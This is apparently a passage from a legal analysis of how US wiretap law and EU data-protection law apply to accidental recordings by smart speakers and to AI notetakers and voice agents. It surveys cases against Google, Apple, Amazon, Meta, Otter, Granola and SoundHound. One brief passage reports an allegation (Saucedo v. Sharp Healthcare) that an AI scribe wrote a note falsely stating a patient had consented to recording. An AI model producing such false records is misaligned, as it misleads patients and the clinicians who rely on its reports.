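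People who are accidentally recorded have two years to sue from when they first had a reasonable opportunity to discover the violation. A company could argue that a device's owner had that opportunity as soon as the recording appeared in their activity log. But many owners don't know they can review their recordings, and guests have no log to check.

### California and other states

State wiretap laws can be stricter than federal law. *Section 632* of the California Penal Code (2024), the part of CIPA that matters most for accidental recording, makes it a crime to intentionally record a "confidential communication" without the consent of all parties. A communication is confidential if the circumstances reasonably indicate that any party wants to keep it among the participants. The section excludes public gatherings and any other situation where the parties may reasonably expect someone to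 overhear or record them.

In *Flanagan v. Flanagan* (2002), the California Supreme Court held that a conversation is confidential if a party reasonably expects that nobody is overhearing or recording it. The law therefore defines private speech by its setting, whatever its subject, and protects a rude remark about the neighbors as fully as a medical diagnosis.

A first offense carries a fine of up to $2,500 per violation, and offenders can also go to jail or prison. People who were illegally recorded can sue for $5,000 per violation or three times their actual losses, whichever is greater, according to the law firm David P. Shapiro Law. California requires everyone's consent to record cell or cordless phone calls, even if the conversation isn't confidential, according to the press freedom group RCFP.

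Most states follow the federal one-party rule. About ten, including Florida, Pennsylvania and Washington, generally require everyone's consent to record a private conversation. Massachusetts prohibits most secret recording, even when the people talking could not expect privacy. Oregon lets one participant record a phone call but generally requires that everyone in a face-to-face conversation know about the recording.

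These differences matter even to people who stay in their own state. In *Kearney v. Salomon Smith Barney* (2006), the California Supreme Court applied California's rule to a brokerage's Georgia office that had recorded calls with clients in California, even though Georgia is a one-party state.

### Can a company intend a mistake?

The companies argue that they are not liable for accidental activations because liability requires intent and an accidental activation is a mistake. Google made this argument when it asked a federal court in California to dismiss the Google Assistant lawsuit, calling false accepts a defect rather than a feature. The plaintiffs replied that Google knew about the defect, had not fixed it and kept the recordings.

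Google was right that the Wiretap Act requires intent. In 1986, Congress replaced the word "willfully" in the Act with "intentionally", and the Senate committee explained that the interception must be the person's "conscious objective". By that standard, a company's knowledge that its wake-word detector will sometimes record by mistake is not enough, because the company does not build the detector to capture those conversations.

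An accidental activation is hard to accept as only a mistake, because the company decides where to set the detector's threshold, whether to sell the speaker, and what to do with the recordings. Law360's *In re Google Assistant Privacy Litigation* describes a class of 30 million consumers. If each had one device that activated by mistake once a month, which is at the low end of the published estimates, Google would have received about a million accidental recordings a day. Google could have predicted that total, even though it could not have predicted any particular recording.

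California's definition of intent strengthens this reply. In *People v. Superior Court (Smith)* (1969), the state's Supreme Court held that people record a confidential conversation intentionally if they want to record one or know to a substantial certainty that their equipment will do so. In *Rojas v. HSBC Card Services* (2018), an appeals court applied this test to a company whose system recorded employees' personal calls along with business ones. The company said it had not meant to record the personal calls, but the court let the lawsuit continue.

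A speaker's maker can answer that it isn't substantially certain to record any particular conversation by accident. Carmakers know that some people will die in their cars, but we don't say that they intend those deaths. The *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of American law, would limit the substantial-certainty test to harm to a particular victim or a small group in one area, which would exclude harm to thirty million consumers across the country. The comparison with carmakers is imperfect, though, because a carmaker gains nothing from a crash, whereas a speaker's maker can use accidental recordings to improve its assistant.

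A company that keeps a recording after recognizing it as accidental, as Meta does when it stores a clip its software has labeled a "false wake", has chosen to keep that particular conversation. But the Wiretap Act prohibits interception, not storage, and it bans the use of a recording only if the interception was illegal. It therefore does not punish a company for later using a recording it made by innocent mistake. Keeping the recording is mainly evidence that the company was content to have it.

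German law has a lower threshold for intent. Section 201 of the Criminal Code makes it a crime to record another person's non-public speech without authorization. People who secretly record their own conversations break this law, because one participant cannot consent for the others. The section requires intent, but under German law a person can act intentionally by recognizing that a result is possible and accepting it.

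A manager who approves a speaker knowing that it will record some private conversations would meet that standard more easily than either American standard. The manager could still argue that they trusted the safeguards to work. German criminal law applies to individuals rather than companies, so prosecutors would also have to show which person was responsible.

| | Wiretap Act | California section 632 | German section 201 |
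|---|---|---|---|
| Speech it protects | Speech with a justified expectation that nobody is intercepting it | Confidential communications | Words not spoken in public |
| Whose consent is needed | One participant's | Every party's | That of each person recorded |
| What counts as intent | Recording as a conscious objective | Wanting to record, or being substantially certain of it | Includes accepting a risk one has recognized |
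| Main penalty | $10,000 or $100 a day in damages; up to five years in prison | $5,000 per violation or triple losses; fines, jail or prison | A fine or up to three years in prison |

### How the judge ruled on Google's defense

In *Order re Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2020), Beth Labson Freeman, a federal judge in northern California, rejected Google's argument about intent. She held that an interception may be intentional if the defendant knows about the defect that causes it and takes no remedial action. She also thought Google's alleged failure to destroy the recordings supported an inference of intent.

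Her ruling drew on earlier cases about known faults. In one, a South Carolina county knew that a recording system meant for jail guards and office staff might be picking up judges' conversations, but never told the judges. In another, customers alleged that Apple knew about a fault that intercepted their messages, let it recur, and charged $19 to fix it.

False accepts are harder to eliminate than those faults, because every wake-word detector makes some errors. Judge Freeman accepted that the law might tolerate a very small error rate, since people also mishear things. The error rate would therefore help determine whether Google acted intentionally, but she did not say how low it would have to be. She also made clear that failing to fix a known defect does not always amount to intent.

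Google's second defense relied on the Wiretap Act's exemption for equipment that a communication provider uses in the ordinary course of its business. It argued that Assistant can't work without sending audio to Google. Judge Freeman replied that false accepts don't help Assistant carry out commands. They might still qualify as incidental to its normal operation if they were unavoidable enough, but that was a question of fact for later in the case.

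She dismissed the Wiretap Act claim anyway, because the plaintiffs had not shown that Google recorded their own private conversations. The 153 accidental recordings that VRT NWS had found belonged to other people. She let the plaintiffs try again and advised them to look through their own recordings.

Their new complaint described specific conversations. Asif Kumandan said his phone had recorded him and his wife talking about barbecue sauce at home. The Galvan family said a device had recorded a private talk about personal responsibility. In her *Order on Defendants' Motion to Dismiss the Third Consolidated Amended Complaint* (2021), Judge Freeman found that these plaintiffs had a reasonable expectation of privacy. She did not require them to reveal more of what they had said, because that would have undermined the privacy they were trying to protect.

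Google objected that accidental recordings were rare. Kumandan had counted five accidental recordings among the seven in his account (71%), and all 11 in Lourdes Galvan's were allegedly accidental. With so few recordings in each account, these proportions may mainly reflect how seldom the plaintiffs gave commands. Judge Freeman left the question of the true rate for a later stage of the case.

She also rejected Google's claim that users had agreed to its use of the recordings. Google's privacy policy mentioned using people's activity to personalize services, but it didn't make clear enough that this included recordings made without a wake word or button press.

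All these rulings came before either side had to prove anything, when a judge must assume that the plaintiffs' factual allegations are true. Kumandan saw an Instagram advertisement for barbecue sauce after the conversation with his wife. Judge Freeman called it "eminently plausible" that Google had disclosed the conversation to Instagram, although the complaint offered little beyond the sequence of events. Her rulings on intent likewise established only that the plaintiffs' theory could succeed, and a jury might still have found that Google's errors were accidental.

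### What the $68 million settlement decided

The court had scheduled a trial for September 2025, but no jury heard the case, and the two sides signed a settlement in January 2026. Judge Freeman gave it final approval on October 13, according to *Google's $68m Assistant privacy settlement wins final court approval* (Rijo, 2026).

About 1.49 million people filed claims. The lawyers receive about $22.7 million in fees and $1 million in costs, which leaves an average of just under $30 per claimant before administrative expenses. Google would have owed $14.9 billion if every claimant had won $10,000 under the Wiretap Act, but that figure exaggerates what the plaintiffs gave up, because many claimants had only bought a device and might never have been able to prove that it recorded a private conversation.

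Rijo reports that people who bought Google devices can expect about $18 to $56, and people claiming that their privacy was violated about $2 to $10. Under the court-approved *Notice of Proposed Class Action Settlement*, payments are based on points. Buyers receive four points for each device, for up to three devices, while someone whose conversation Google recorded by accident receives one point. A person who bought three devices therefore gets 12 times as much as a family member who was accidentally recorded by one of them.

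Earlier rulings in the case help explain this formula. The court had allowed buyers to sue as a group for breach of contract and unfair competition. It had refused to certify a class of users with accidental recordings, which left the plaintiffs with the more direct privacy complaint in a weaker position. Wiretap claims are difficult to bring as a group because each person may have to show that a device recorded them and that the conversation was private. Buyers can rely more on what Google told all of them.

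Google denies wrongdoing, and according to the notice, the court has not decided who was right. The settlement prevents class members who didn't opt out from suing Google over the same claims. It doesn't determine whether false accepts violate the Wiretap Act, and it doesn't set an acceptable error rate for other companies.

### The cases against Apple, Amazon and Meta

*Lopez v. Apple* followed much the same course. Siri users sued in August 2019, soon after The Guardian reported what Apple's contractors were hearing. Judge Jeffrey White dismissed their complaint in February 2021 because they relied on press reports without showing that Siri had recorded their own private conversations. After they added more detail, he let most of the case proceed that September.

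Apple agreed to pay $95 million in a settlement, Parameter reports. The two sides filed the agreement on December 31, 2024, and the court later approved it. Users could claim up to $20 per device for up to five devices, but they had to swear that Siri had activated by mistake during a conversation they meant to keep private. Apple denied wrongdoing, and the settlement, like Google's, left the question of intent undecided.

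The Alexa class action, *Garner v. Amazon*, began in Seattle in 2021. The plaintiffs allege that Amazon recorded conversations not meant for Alexa and kept them for its own use. In July 2025, Judge Robert Lasnik certified a nationwide class of people who had registered Alexa devices, allowing them to pursue claims together under Washington State's consumer protection law. As in the Google case, the certified claims concerned the company's treatment of its customers. The certification did not decide whether Amazon had broken the law.

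*Meta AI Glasses Lawsuit* (Levine, 2026) describes the newest case, *Subia v. Meta*, which a California man filed in federal court on October 19, 2026. He says he bought Meta's smart glasses in Sacramento in January and wore them every day. He alleges that they recorded sensitive conversations with family, friends, doctors and financial institutions without anyone saying "Hey Meta", and that the recordings appear in his voice log. He is suing under the California Invasion of Privacy Act (CIPA) and seeks $5,000 per violation. As of November 27, Meta had not responded in court and no judge had certified a class.

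Intent may be harder to prove against Meta than against Google. Google's false accepts continued for years, whereas Meta's problem was apparently recent and Meta soon said it was fixed. A prompt fix would help Meta rebut a claim that it took no remedial action.

Much depends on what caused the problem and when Meta learned of it. The plaintiff could also argue that Meta must have expected some "false wakes", because it has a policy for storing them.

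The proposed class in *Subia* consists of Californians who bought the glasses. Section 632 also requires consent from the friends and doctors who talked to the buyers, but they are not in the class unless they also bought a pair that recorded them.

### A quarrel in California

Suppose a couple in San Diego are arguing in their kitchen when the husband says "I messed up", a phrase that researchers found can wake an Echo. Amazon's server also mistakes the phrase for "Alexa", and Amazon receives and stores ten seconds of the argument.

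The conversation is almost certainly confidential under section 632, because the couple are at home and have no reason to think anyone else is listening. Amazon might argue that people who own an Echo know it sometimes wakes by mistake and should expect the occasional recording. Accepting that argument would be harsh, since people would have less legal protection the more often their devices malfunctioned.

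Consent is also a problem for Amazon. If the wife set up the Echo, Amazon could argue that she agreed to accidental recordings when she accepted its terms. Judge Freeman's ruling on Google's privacy policy suggests that the terms would establish her consent only if they clearly disclosed such recordings. Even then, the husband may never have agreed to anything, and California requires consent from both of them.

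The outcome would therefore depend mainly on intent. The couple would try to show that Amazon knew how often its speakers made this kind of mistake, could have reduced these errors, and chose to keep the recordings. Amazon would point to the server check and its other efforts to prevent false activations. If the couple won, each could seek $5,000. A second accidental recording during the same argument might entitle each of them to another $5,000 if the court treated it as a separate violation.

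Intent could matter again if the couple divorced and the wife wanted to play the clip in court. Section 632 bars illegal recordings of confidential conversations from evidence. If Amazon had recorded the argument by innocent mistake, it would not have violated the section, and the husband could not use that rule to keep the clip out.

### The same quarrel in Texas, with a guest

Suppose the couple live in Texas, a one-party-consent state, and a friend is at the table when they start arguing. Both Texas law and the federal Wiretap Act would allow any of the three to record the conversation. The friend's presence doesn't make the conversation public, because the couple chose to let the friend hear them, not Amazon.

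One-party consent doesn't help Amazon unless one of the three people agreed to the recording in advance. The rule assumes that people who confide in someone accept the risk that this person will repeat or record what they say. When a smart speaker activates by mistake, nobody in the conversation has chosen to record it. Amazon is not a party to the conversation either, since the three were talking to each other and not to Alexa.

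Texas allows a conversation to be recorded if one participant consents. A pendant that records all day can therefore carry less legal risk there than a speaker that records for four seconds by accident. The pendant's wearer takes part in the conversation and has agreed to record it, so a friend who is recorded has no claim under the one-party rule. No participant consented to the speaker's recording, so its maker needs another defense, most likely lack of intent.

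Amazon could try to get consent in advance by telling owners plainly that the Echo will sometimes record by mistake and asking them to accept this. In California, the wife's agreement would not cover her husband or their friend. In Texas, if a court accepted her agreement as consent to accidental recordings, it would cover everyone she was talking to, so one tap during setup could remove a guest's protection under wiretap law without the guest seeing the screen.

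The wife's consent would cover only conversations she took part in. If the couple went upstairs to finish their argument and the friend phoned someone from the kitchen, the wife would not be a party to the call. Her agreement with Amazon would not allow the Echo to record it, even in Texas.

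## When an AI company counts as an eavesdropper

Google and Apple could argue that their assistants recorded people by mistake. The maker of an AI notetaker can't, because customers buy its product to record conversations. It usually argues instead that its software is just a tool used by someone who was entitled to hear the conversation, such as the host of a meeting.

### Party, third party or tool

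A party is someone taking part in a conversation. A third party is anyone else who learns what the parties are saying. A tool is something a party uses to hear or record the conversation, and the law treats what it does as the party's own act. If Dev tapes a phone call with Maria, his recorder is a tool. If he secretly lets his brother listen in, the brother is a third party.

Courts still rely on two telephone cases to decide who counts as an eavesdropper. In *Rogers v. Ulrich* (1975), a California appeals court held that a man who taped his own call had not eavesdropped, because people always know that the person they are talking to is listening. In *Ribas v. Clark* (1985), a woman asked someone to listen in on a call with her ex-husband. The California Supreme Court held that the ex-husband could sue the listener, an "unannounced second auditor" who heard his words as he spoke them.

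An AI notetaker resembles both cases. A participant switches it on, as they would a tape recorder, but a company receives the conversation.

### Section 631 and its two tests

Section 631 is the wiretapping provision of CIPA. The US District Court for the Northern District of California sets out its text in *Taylor v. ConverseNow Technologies, Inc* (2025). It applies to anyone who:

- taps a telephone line or makes an unauthorized connection to it;
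- reads or tries to learn the contents of a message in transit without the consent of all parties;
- uses information obtained in either of those ways; or
- helps someone else do any of these things.

Suits against AI companies rely mainly on section 631's ban on learning a message's contents in transit. Unlike section 632, this ban doesn't require the conversation to be confidential. But its wording fits phone and video calls better than in-person conversation, for which section 632 is more useful. Parties to a conversation are exempt from section 631 but not from section 632, so a Californian who secretly records her own private call can violate section 632.

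Federal judges have used two tests to decide whether a software vendor is a third party. Under the extension test, a vendor is a third party only if it uses the conversation for its own purposes. *Graham v. Noom* (2021) concerned FullStory, a company whose software let the dieting business Noom replay its website visitors' clicks and keystrokes. Nobody alleged that FullStory used the data for its own purposes, so the judge treated it as an extension of Noom, like the tape recorder in *Rogers*. Under the capability test, which another judge applied to similar software in *Javier v. Assurance IQ* (2023), a vendor is a third party if it is able to use the data for its own purposes, even if it doesn't.

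| What the vendor can do with a conversation | Extension test | Capability test |
|---|---|---|
| Only pass it to the client | Tool | Tool |
| Use it for itself, but it doesn't | Tool | Third party |
| Use it for itself, and it does | Third party | Third party |

The main argument for the capability test comes from the structure of section 631, which punishes using intercepted information separately from learning it. If learning a message's contents were illegal only when the vendor also used them, the separate ban on use would add almost nothing. The *Ribas* court also didn't ask what the listener planned to do with the information.

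The test's weakness is that it could count well-behaved vendors as eavesdroppers, since most cloud companies could probably read their clients' data if they wanted to. Judges have limited the test somewhat by requiring plaintiffs to show how the vendor could use the data. One judge initially ruled for the software company Salesforce because the complaint did not show that Salesforce could do anything with customers' chats except pass them to its client.

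The choice between the tests matters most for a vendor that promises not to train AI models on the speech it captures. It matters less for companies that do train on captured speech, since they are third parties under both tests.

### How the tests apply to recent cases

The main cases are at early stages, and no court has found any of these companies liable.

| Case | Court | Who is suing | Latest known stage |
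|---|---|---|---|
| *Ambriz v. Google* | Northern District of California | People who called customer service | Google's motion to dismiss the third amended complaint (September 2026) |
| *In re Otter.AI Privacy Litigation* | Northern District of California | People recorded in online meetings | Main claims allowed to proceed (August 13, 2026) |
| *Chamberlain v. Granola* | Northern District of California | A participant in online meetings | Complaint (July 30, 2026) |
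| *Thompson v. SoundHound AI* | Alameda County Superior Court, California | A restaurant customer | Complaint (late July 2026) |
| *Thele v. Google* | Northern District of California | Users of Gmail, Chat and Meet | Dismissed July 7, 2026; since amended |

In *Ambriz v. Google*, Misael Ambriz alleged that Google's call center software had listened to his call to Verizon. The judge dismissed his first complaint because CIPA exempts telephone companies and their agents, according to ClassAction.org's *Google's Cloud Contact Center AI Records Customer Service Calls Without Consent*. Ambriz and other callers filed a new complaint, which the court allowed to proceed on February 10, 2025. ZwillGen's *Federal Judge Allows Google Customer Service AI Class Action to Proceed* (2025) explains that the judge chose the capability test. Google's terms allowed it to use call data for its own purposes with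 the business client's permission, which was enough to suggest that it had the capability.

The callers have since amended their complaint. On September 10, 2026, Google filed its final arguments for dismissing the latest version, according to MLex's *Google files reply in support of dismissing US wiretap case* (2026).

*AI Transcription Tools* (Charfoos, Reed and Chaskes, 2026), an April article from the law firm Paul Hastings, describes an unnamed customer-service case in the same district. The software transcribed calls and offered "smart replies", and the court relied on the vendor's "mere capability" to use the data. These details match *Ambriz*, so the article probably describes the 2025 ruling rather than a new one.

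The Otter litigation combines four suits filed in August and September 2025. The lead plaintiff, Justin Brewer, never had an Otter account but was on a call with somebody who did. Otter argued that its notetaker acts for the account holder. On August 13, 2026, Judge Eumi Lee rejected that argument for now because the plaintiffs had plausibly alleged that Otter kept conversations to develop its own AI models. Baird Holm's *Core Privacy Claims Against AI Note Taking Platform Survive Dismissal* (2026) explains that she relied on alleged use and not just capability, so her reasoning should satisfy both the use test and the capability test.

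She let claims under the federal Wiretap Act, CIPA and an Illinois law on biometric data such as voiceprints proceed, but dismissed claims that Otter had broken computer-hacking laws. O'Connell reports in *Your AI Notetaker Just Became A Liability* that claims for invasion of privacy survived only for a plaintiff who described a call with a medical provider. Plaintiffs who had only called their conversations "sensitive" needed to say more. The subject of a conversation mattered for the privacy claim but not for the section 631 claim.

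Judge Lee decided only that the plaintiffs could continue their case against Otter, which can still dispute what it did with the recordings. O'Connell, a consultant to wealth managers, goes further and writes that a court has held that a notetaker company can be liable as an eavesdropper.

In *Chamberlain v. Granola*, Tarra Chamberlain, who lives in Florida, alleges that another participant's Granola app captured her online meetings without her knowledge. *The Wave Continues to Build* (Saladrigas, Farley and Lewis, 2026) reports that Granola's website advertises, "Other people in the room won't know it's there." Granola offers a chat message and a video watermark to notify participants, but a customer has to turn them on.

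Granola says it doesn't save audio, but that may not protect it under section 631, because transcribing people as they speak is a way of learning what they say in transit. Chamberlain also alleges that Granola trains its models on anonymized meeting data by default under some plans, which would make it a third party under either test. Its customers can opt out of this training, but the other people in their meetings can't.

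In *Thompson v. SoundHound*, the plaintiff called a Chipotle restaurant and a SoundHound voice agent answered. She alleges that it transcribed the call and took her name and card details, and that SoundHound kept the information to improve its AI. Bleicher and Landis (2026) note in *The Call is Coming from Inside the AI as Wiretap Claims Multiply* that she quotes SoundHound's privacy policy as evidence that the company uses calls for its own purposes. She is suing under sections 631 and 632, and also under section 632.7, California's rule on cell and cordless calls.

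SoundHound could argue that it was a party to the conversation, since its software was talking to her. ConverseNow, whose voice agent takes orders for Domino's, made a similar argument in *Taylor*. The judge rejected it on August 11, 2025, because the customer had called Domino's, heard a Domino's greeting, and believed she was talking only to Domino's.

The argument is better than that result suggests. As in *Rogers*, a caller knows that whoever answers is listening, and few people would accuse an outside call center of wiretapping for answering in a restaurant's name. The stronger complaint against SoundHound is that it allegedly kept the calls for its own use, which the restaurant's customers had no reason to expect.

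### The crime-or-tort exception

The federal Wiretap Act is harder to use against notetakers, because the person who switches on the software has consented. Chamberlain relies on the Act's exception for recordings made in order to commit a crime or tort:

1. A Granola customer's consent would normally make the recording lawful under the Wiretap Act.
2. It does not if the purpose of the recording was to commit a crime or tort.
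3. Granola captured her conversations in violation of CIPA and other laws.
4. Therefore, the customer's consent does not protect Granola.

Barnes & Thornburg's *AI Note-Taking Tools, Silent Recording, and the Consent Problem* (2026) identifies a serious gap between the third step and the conclusion. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, requires an unlawful purpose beyond the interception itself, but the wrongs Chamberlain alleges are essentially the recording. In *Sussman v. American Broadcasting Companies* (1999), a reporter secretly filmed coworkers at a telephone psychic service. The Ninth Circuit said that the recording may have been illegal under state law, but that the test was what ABC intended to do with it.

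This limit makes sense because without it, every secret recording that broke California's all-party rule would also break federal law, and the federal one-party rule would have almost no effect in California.

Chamberlain's best reply is that Granola also planned to train AI models on her words. The Otter plaintiffs make this argument, according to Morrison Foerster's *A MoFo Privacy Minute Q&A*, saying that training on their conversations was itself an intrusion on their privacy and a conversion, meaning a wrongful taking of property. Training happens after the recording, so it fits the Ninth Circuit's rule better. O'Connell reports that Judge Lee found the Otter plaintiffs' tortious-purpose theory plausible, in a ruling issued one day after Barnes & Thornburg published its analysis.

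The reply still works only if training is a tort. Conversion is a poor fit, since people still have their words after a company copies them. Intrusion is more promising, but Granola can respond that it anonymizes the data and that its purpose was to provide notes and earn money. The last point isn't a complete answer, because the Ninth Circuit also said in *Sussman* that a lawful purpose does not excuse an unlawful one alongside it.

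If the federal claim fails, Chamberlain would have to rely on California law even though she lives in Florida. Barnes & Thornburg expects this would make it much harder for her to represent people across the country.

A company may also have a federal defense that doesn't depend on consent. In *Lisota v. Heartland Dental*, a caller sued over AI that transcribed and analyzed calls to dental clinics. On January 13, 2026, a federal court in Illinois dismissed the case under the Wiretap Act's exemption for communication providers acting in the ordinary course of business. According to Farley and Saladrigas's *Recent GenAI Class Actions Build on Early Successes and Break New Ground* (2026), the judge considered the AI analysis essential to the phone service RingCentral was selling. The judge wrote that using calls to refine the AI was "at minimum incidental" to that service (quoted in Inside Class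 Actions).

The court in Illinois therefore treated as ordinary business the kind of use that helped make Otter a third party in California. RingCentral provided the phone service, but Granola and Otter capture meetings that Zoom or Microsoft carries, so they may find the exemption harder to use. *Lisota* also involved no claim under CIPA, which helps explain why plaintiffs prefer to sue in California.

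### Standing: what *Thele* required

Before a federal court considers whether a company broke the law, plaintiffs must show standing, meaning that the company's conduct caused them a concrete injury. In *Thele v. Google*, two users alleged that Google had turned on Gemini, its AI assistant, in Gmail, Chat and Meet without their consent. They said Gemini "could have" obtained financial, medical and employment information.

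Judge Noel Wise dismissed the case on July 7, 2026. As Wen explains on the legal blog Inside Class Actions, the plaintiffs had not identified any personal data that Gemini had accessed or used. They also couldn't seek an order against future access, because they could remove the risk by turning off the feature.

The ruling is consistent with the capability test because the two concern different facts. Under the test, a court considers what the vendor could do with a plaintiff's conversation once the vendor has received it. The plaintiffs in *Thele* had not shown that Google's AI had obtained anything of theirs. Judge Freeman and Judge White dismissed early complaints against Google Assistant and Siri for a similar reason.

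The *Thele* plaintiffs had amended their complaint by October 22, according to Bleicher and Landis. No ruling on the new version appears to have been published. To succeed, the plaintiffs will probably have to name messages or meetings that Gemini processed.

Judge Lee found standing in the Otter case because the plaintiffs alleged that Otter had recorded, transcribed and kept their private conversations, as MLex's *US judge allows core privacy claims against Otter.ai to proceed* (2026) reports. They did not have to show they had lost money. The judge in *Lisota* had also accepted that secret listening was an injury in itself, but dismissed the case on other grounds.

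Under these rulings, showing a risk of future harm should be easier for bystanders than for Google's users, who could turn Gemini off. Someone in a meeting with a Granola customer has no setting to change. But proving that a recording happened is harder for bystanders, because an invisible notetaker leaves them with no log and perhaps no idea that it was running. Thompson's lawyers may have avoided federal claims partly to stay in state court, where Bleicher and Landis say the standing rules can be less strict.

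### What could count as a bystander's consent

A bystander can consent expressly, by saying yes, or by implication, by continuing to talk after learning about the recording. Courts have clearly accepted implied consent after a spoken notice at the start of a phone call. In *Kearney*, the brokerage case from 2006, the California Supreme Court said that a business could lawfully record callers if it told them at the outset, since anyone who objected could hang up. Charfoos and colleagues also cite *Rojas v. HSBC*, which returned to the appeals court in 2023. The court found that the plaintiff had impliedly consented to the recording of her calls.

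But a notice may not cover everything a company does with a call. Thompson was told her call "will be recorded", but she argues that this didn't tell her a separate AI company would receive it and use it for its own purposes. Farley and Saladrigas warn that a standard recording notice may not be enough when another company is analyzing the call at the same time. Adding one sentence to the notice would remove much of that risk, though some customers would hang up.

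Staying in a meeting after a notetaker appears is weaker evidence of consent. One can reasonably infer agreement from someone who sees the notetaker, knows what it does and could easily leave. But an employee whose manager is running the meeting may feel unable to object, and someone who joins by phone may never see the list of participants. By default, Granola gives people less notice than a visible notetaker does.

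A light on a pendant or a pair of glasses is even weaker evidence of consent. The recent cases concern phone calls and online meetings, so they do not address whether a light can establish it. Under the reasoning in *Kearney*, the light would have to make people aware of the recording early enough for them to object. The webcam study suggests that many people would miss the light, and those who noticed it might think it meant the battery was charging.

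Written records of consent can also be unreliable. In *Saucedo v. Sharp Healthcare*, a patient alleges that an AI scribe recorded a medical visit without consent and then produced a note falsely stating that the patient had agreed. A clinic that relied on such a note would be using the software's own output as evidence that the patient had consented to the recording.

The safest method for a meeting is to ask each person aloud. Bloomberg Government's *AI Notetaking Poses Wiretapping, Discovery, and Ethical Pitfalls* (2026) suggests a roll call, with procedures for people who join late, object or change their minds. Otter leaves this to its account holders, telling them to "make sure you have the necessary permissions". A roll call would be tedious in a weekly team meeting, and it wouldn't work in a café because someone wearing a pendant doesn't know most of the people within range.

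### California's vetoed bill on wearable recorders

In 2026, California lawmakers tried to regulate wearable recorders directly. Senate Bill 1130, by State Senator Eloise Gómez Reyes, would have made it a crime to use one to record people without their explicit consent in parts of a business where they reasonably expected privacy, such as a changing room or doctor's office. The August version set penalties of up to a year in jail and a fine of up to $1,500 per violation, according to the employment law blog Workplace Privacy Report. The bill defined a wearable recorder as a device "designed to be worn on or attached to the body, rather than held", which would include pendants as well as glasses.

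The bill would also have required manufacturers, from 2028, to include a light or other signal showing when a wearable was recording sound or video. It would have banned selling technology for hiding that signal.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on September 30, 2026. He said that its definition of a wearable recording device was too broad and that California already prohibits recording people without consent in places generally considered private (Austin, 2026, *Newsom vetoes measure that would have penalized the use of smart glasses*). However, he acknowledged the privacy risks of wearable cameras (Sataua, 2026, *Newsom agrees smart glasses need privacy rules*). No override was reported before the legislature's two-year session ended on November 30, so supporters would need to introduce a new bill.

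Newsom had a point about duplication, since section 632 already covers secretly recording a patient's conversation with a doctor. But section 632 doesn't require a device to signal that it is recording. The bill's requirement for a signal would have helped people near audio-only glasses.

The bill's recording offense applied only to offices and shops that serve the public, so someone recorded at home, such as a dinner guest, would still have had to rely on CIPA.

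## Data protection law and the duty to collect no more than needed

Under European data protection law, a company that receives a recording must have a valid reason for it, keep no more than it needs and delete it on time, whether the company made the recording deliberately or by accident. A couple in Lisbon whose argument an Echo recorded by mistake would therefore not have to show that Amazon acted intentionally, whereas a couple in San Diego would.

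The main EU data protection law is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018. The regulation, published on EUR-Lex, covers any information relating to an identifiable person. "Processing" includes recording, storing and erasing that information. A company that decides why and how to process the data is a controller, and one that handles data on another's behalf is a processor. The maker of a smart speaker is normally a controller.

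Fines can reach €20 million or 4% of a company's worldwide annual revenue, whichever is higher. In *Deutsche Wohnen* (2023), the EU Court of Justice held that regulators can fine a company only for an intentional or negligent violation. A maker that knows its speakers wake by mistake and keeps the recordings anyway would have trouble showing that it wasn't at least negligent. Regulators don't have to prove fault to order deletion.

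### Purpose, minimisation and storage

Article 5 of the GDPR sets out the principles that limit what a company can do with a recording:

- **Purpose limitation:** the company must collect data for specified, explicit and legitimate purposes, and may not later use it in a way that is incompatible with them.
- **Data minimisation:** the data must be adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary for those purposes.
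- **Storage limitation:** the company may keep data that identifies people only for as long as the purposes require.

How much data is "necessary" depends on the purpose. To set a timer, an assistant needs the audio of the request only until it has worked out the words. Ireland's Data Protection Commission explains in *Principles of Data Protection* that a company should process personal data only if it could not reasonably achieve its purpose by other means. A company that could train its wake-word detector on recordings from paid volunteers would therefore struggle to justify using its customers' bedroom conversations. It could reply that volunteers in a studio rarely produce the accidental triggers that occur in real homes.

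A company might also try to avoid minimisation by describing its purpose broadly. If a pendant's purpose is to "remember anything that may be useful", almost every conversation is relevant. The requirement for a specified purpose limits this tactic, and so does *Schrems v Meta* (2024), in which the Court of Justice held that Meta could not use all the personal data it had gathered for targeted advertising without any limit on time or type. A pendant's maker has a better argument than Meta did because its customers want a complete record, although the people talking to them may not.

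### Lawful bases and the extra rule for devices

Under Article 6 of the GDPR, a company needs at least one of six lawful bases for processing personal data. The most relevant to voice assistants are consent, a contract with the person the data is about, and the company's legitimate interests, unless that person's interests and rights outweigh them. Consent must be specific, informed and unambiguous, and people must give it through a statement or a clear action. Someone who keeps talking near a recording pendant with its light on has probably not consented in this sense, even though an American court might infer consent from similar behavior.

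Article 9 of the GDPR also bans processing certain sensitive data, including data about health, sex life, religion, political opinions and ethnic origin, unless an exception such as explicit consent applies. Whether intimate speech gets this extra protection therefore depends on its content. Mention of a diagnosis is covered, but mention of a debt or a rude remark about the neighbors is protected only by the general rules.

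Article 5(3) of a separate law, the ePrivacy Directive, is best known as the reason for cookie banners. It requires companies to get consent before storing information on someone's device or reading information already there, unless this is needed to transmit a communication or strictly necessary for a service the user explicitly requested.

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national regulators, explained how data protection law applies to voice assistants in its *Guidelines 02/2021 on virtual voice assistants*. The EDPB considers that Article 5(3) of the ePrivacy Directive applies because an assistant reads sound held on the speaker or phone. It noted that regulators would have to reconsider this for devices that handle requests without a server.

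| Why the company uses a recording | Does it need consent, according to the EDPB? |
|---|---|
| To carry out a command | No, because the user requested the service |
| To improve speech recognition, including through human review | Yes |
| To recognize a user by voice | Yes, and the consent must be explicit |
| To choose advertisements | Yes |

The human review that Amazon, Apple and Google carried out in 2019 belongs in the second row. The EDPB reasons that an assistant already works when the customer buys it, so improving it is not necessary to fulfill the customer's contract.

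### The regulators' view of accidental recordings

The guidelines are not binding law, but they show how regulators are likely to approach a case. The EDPB uses the term "accidental users" for people who unknowingly make a request. They include people whose words sound like the wake word and a guest who says "computer" without knowing that the owner chose it as the wake word.

The EDPB considers it "highly unlikely" that either exception in Article 5(3) covers an accidental activation, because nobody has requested anything. It also considers it highly unlikely that one could count as consent. A company could argue that the owner requested an assistant that listens for its name, and that checking doubtful sounds on a server is part of that service. This is a reasonable defense of sending the second or so of sound needed for the check, but not of keeping a recording that fails the check.

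The guidelines acknowledge that unwanted transmissions are likely, but they do not set an acceptable error rate. Judge Freeman did not set one in the Google Assistant case either.

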